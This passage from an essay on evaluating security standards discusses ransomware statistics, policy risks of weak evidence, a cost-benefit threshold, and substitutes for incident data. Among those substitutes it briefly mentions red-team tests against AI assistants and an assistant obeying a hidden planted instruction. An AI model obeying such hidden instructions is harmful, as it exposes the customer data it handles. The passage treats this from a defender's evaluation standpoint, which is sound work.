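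Even with the right dates, the number could mean that the operations prevented a larger rise, that they pushed the gangs towards other victims or, as the council adds, that they helped too little to justify their cost. There is some evidence that attackers moved. Duo's *Challenges remain in evaluating ransomware crackdowns* quotes a researcher who saw a "fairly significant" dip in reported attacks in the month after the authorities took down the Hive gang. The criminals who had used Hive's software then switched to other gangs' software. Computer Weekly describes a similar slowdown after the LockBit operation, followed by a December and January in which the gangs' websites listed 61 percent more victims than a year earlier. An evaluator who looked only at the first month after either operation would have judged it a success.

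Other counts moved differently. Cybersecurity Dive reports that US officials tracked 4,506 attacks worldwide in 2023 and 2,321 in the first half of 2024. Doubling the half-year figure gives 4,642, a rise of only 3 percent. Microsoft counted attacks on its own customers and didn't say in its statement how many it had each year, so some of its increase could come from having more customers. Adjusting for growth of this kind can change the trend. The council describes a 2015 study by Eric Jardine that adjusted cybercrime figures for the growth of the internet and its users, and found that most of the figures had improved or at least not worsened.

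The count also leaves out harm. Microsoft reported a threefold fall in attacks that reached the stage where criminals encrypt the victim's files. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this was a fall in the share of attacks, over two years. If the whole fall had happened in the same year as the rise, the number of encrypted victims would have dropped by about 8 percent (2.75 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.92). If the share had fallen at a steady rate over both years, the number would have risen by about 59 percent (2.75 ÷ √3 ≈ 1.59). Also, many gangs now harm victims by stealing data and threatening to publish it. In 2024, one group did this to more than 100 customers of the data company Snowflake without encrypting anything.

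Microsoft's figures therefore support the claim that its customers faced many more ransomware attacks than the year before, but they don't support any conclusion about whether the police operations helped.

### What weak evaluations do to policy

Evaluations made without the data can lead governments to keep useless controls. If attacks happen to decrease in the year a standard takes effect, all of its provisions seem to have helped. Useless controls take time as well as money. If a small firm's only security specialist spends one day a week on one, they have a fifth less time for everything else.

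Governments can also drop useful controls, and logging requirements are most at risk. As the invented example showed, better logs can raise the number of recorded incidents while the real number falls. An official who then removed the logging requirement would see recorded incidents drop again and might take this as proof of a good decision. A rule that firms accept vulnerability reports is also at risk because it raises vulnerability counts.

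Certification can become a goal in itself. If insurers offer discounts for a certificate and customers demand one, firms have reason to look for the cheapest assessor, and officials have reason to report how many certificates they have issued. Officials can also complete a policy measure whether or not it works. The implementation plan for the US National Cybersecurity Strategy had no outcome measures, and the Atlantic Council notes that the strategy itself gave one paragraph, on its last page, to assessing effectiveness.

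Poor data on losses makes it easier for officials to defend whatever policy they already prefer. The council collected estimates of worldwide cybercrime losses in 2022 that range from about $5 billion to $8.4 trillion. Some count only reported losses, while others try to count all losses. An official can make almost any programme look worthwhile or wasteful by choosing one of these estimates.

The most lasting damage is the loss of the baseline, because later evaluators can't collect past logs, even with better methods. If a government relies on a weak evaluation to make a standard compulsory everywhere on the same day, it loses the comparison group as well.

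### The case for acting first

Waiting for good data can also lead to harm. In the invented example, detecting the standard's effect could take almost five years, and delaying adoption until then would allow about 100 preventable incidents. Gekker and colleagues argue that, without common standards, each organisation must work out for itself what secure AI means, which duplicates effort and leaves gaps. They also think it is better to set standards before AI systems become deeply embedded in critical functions.

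But the password rule also seemed sensible when it was introduced. A compulsory standard is also hard to withdraw once firms have paid for certificates and assessors have built businesses on them.

How much evidence a government needs before acting should depend on the price of the control. A control is worth its cost on average if

q × r × L > c

where q is the probability that it works, r is the amount by which it cuts the yearly risk if it does, L is the loss from an incident, including customers' losses, and c is the yearly cost per organisation. Suppose there is an even chance that a control cuts the risk by 1 percentage point. If it costs $1,000 a year, it is worthwhile only if an incident costs more than $200,000. At $100 a year, the threshold is $20,000. Cheap controls therefore make sense on weak evidence, while expensive ones need better evidence first.

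It also matters how much a control depends on people. The password rule relied on millions of people choosing unpredictable passwords. Software enforces a limit on which accounts an email assistant can open, so the limit should hold whether or not staff care about it. People can still get round it, for example by pasting customer records into a private AI account, but it can fail in fewer ways. It is reasonable to require controls like this now and to be more cautious about those that depend on people's patience.

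A government can act early and still evaluate a standard. It can announce the standard a year before it takes effect and use that year for the baseline, although firms that comply early will make the baseline less clear. It can also choose by lottery which firms get help first, and set a date on which each control will lapse unless someone produces evidence for it.

### What can stand in for outcome data

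While incidents are still too few to count, evaluators can use four substitutes.

In adversarial testing, skilled testers attack a system and adapt until they succeed or run out of time. A successful attack proves that the control can fail, but a failed one means much less unless the testers report how long they tried and what they knew about the system. Comparing the effort needed to attack adopters and non-adopters is more informative. If testers need 40 hours to extract customer records from a typical adopter and 5 hours from a similar non-adopter, the standard probably makes attacks harder, though this alone doesn't show how many real attackers would give up.

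The planted attacks described earlier can support the claim that a standard stops attacks of that kind. They are weaker evidence of how much it reduces successful attacks overall, because the mix of planted attacks may differ from the mix of real ones. Suppose a standard halves the success of attacks that arrive by email and has no effect on others. If 90 percent of the planted attacks arrive by email, the test will show a 45 percent fall in successful attacks. If only 60 percent of real attacks arrive by email, the real fall is 30 percent. Threat intelligence and the panel's logs can help the evaluator choose a realistic mix.

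A near miss, such as when an assistant obeys a hidden instruction but another control blocks its reply, shows which control prevented the harm. An effective standard turns incidents into near misses, so a rise in near misses can be a sign that it is working. The evaluator should look at the share of serious attacks that end in harm. If 40 incidents and 60 near misses become 20 incidents and 80 near misses, the share falls from 40 to 20 percent. But better logging alone can also lower the share. If firms still have 40 incidents but now notice 140 near misses, the share falls to 22 percent with no improvement in security. Near misses are therefore evidence of a standard's effect only if detection stayed the same.

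Expert estimates are the quickest substitute for data, and the weakest. For Gekker and colleagues' paper, 14 workshop participants scored possible priorities for AI security, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. The paper combined these scores with how much work was already under way to estimate cost-effectiveness. Setting AI security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Participants were scoring future work, so the rankings are not evidence that an existing standard has reduced harm.

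The paper also shows why it matters who the experts are. Specifications for adversarial testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, the research organisation that oversaw the paper's review, asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Estimates like these are best used to decide what to study first and to supply a rough value for q in the formula above. Experts can make them more useful by giving numbers that can be checked later, such as how many of 1,000 adopters will have an incident next year.

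### What to build first when money is short

An evaluator with little money should first pay for records that nobody can recover later, and only then for sources that other people already collect and keep.

1. **The panel.** Recruit adopters and non-adopters, and record each one's registration number, AI systems and date of adoption. This costs little, and without it there is no denominator and no way to join the other sources.
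2. **Logs.** Agree on the fields and on how long each organisation will keep them. Storage is much cheaper than analysis, and the evaluator can pay for the analysis later.
3. **Incidents and losses.** Send every member the same short, confidential questionnaire each year. People forget, and many of these incidents will never appear in an insurer's files or a public database.
4. **Planted attacks.** Start in the baseline year, because nobody can measure last year's detection rate. They also provide the first evidence on whether the controls work, long before there are enough real incidents.
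5. **Honeypots.** Run a few decoys, unchanged, to track the threat level. They come after planted attacks because the comparison group already allows for changes that affect adopters and non-adopters alike.
6. **Links to certificates, insurance claims and official reports.** Sign the agreements early, but leave the matching until there is something to match. Insurers and agencies keep these records for their own purposes.
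7. **Threat-intelligence feeds and vulnerability databases.** Start with the free ones, and only when a question calls for them.

The panel should be large even if the budget is small, because an organisation that joins in the third year has no baseline. Testing with planted attacks requires far fewer organisations than counting harmful incidents, so the evaluator can ask thousands to keep logs and answer a questionnaire, and pay to test a few hundred of them.

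A national system for sharing incident data would help every later evaluation, but it is a poor first choice for a single evaluator. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked information sharing near the top for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness, and Gekker and colleagues note that many of the most important priorities are also among the most costly and complex. Such a system could take years to agree on, and firms will delete this year's logs long before then unless someone asks them to keep them.
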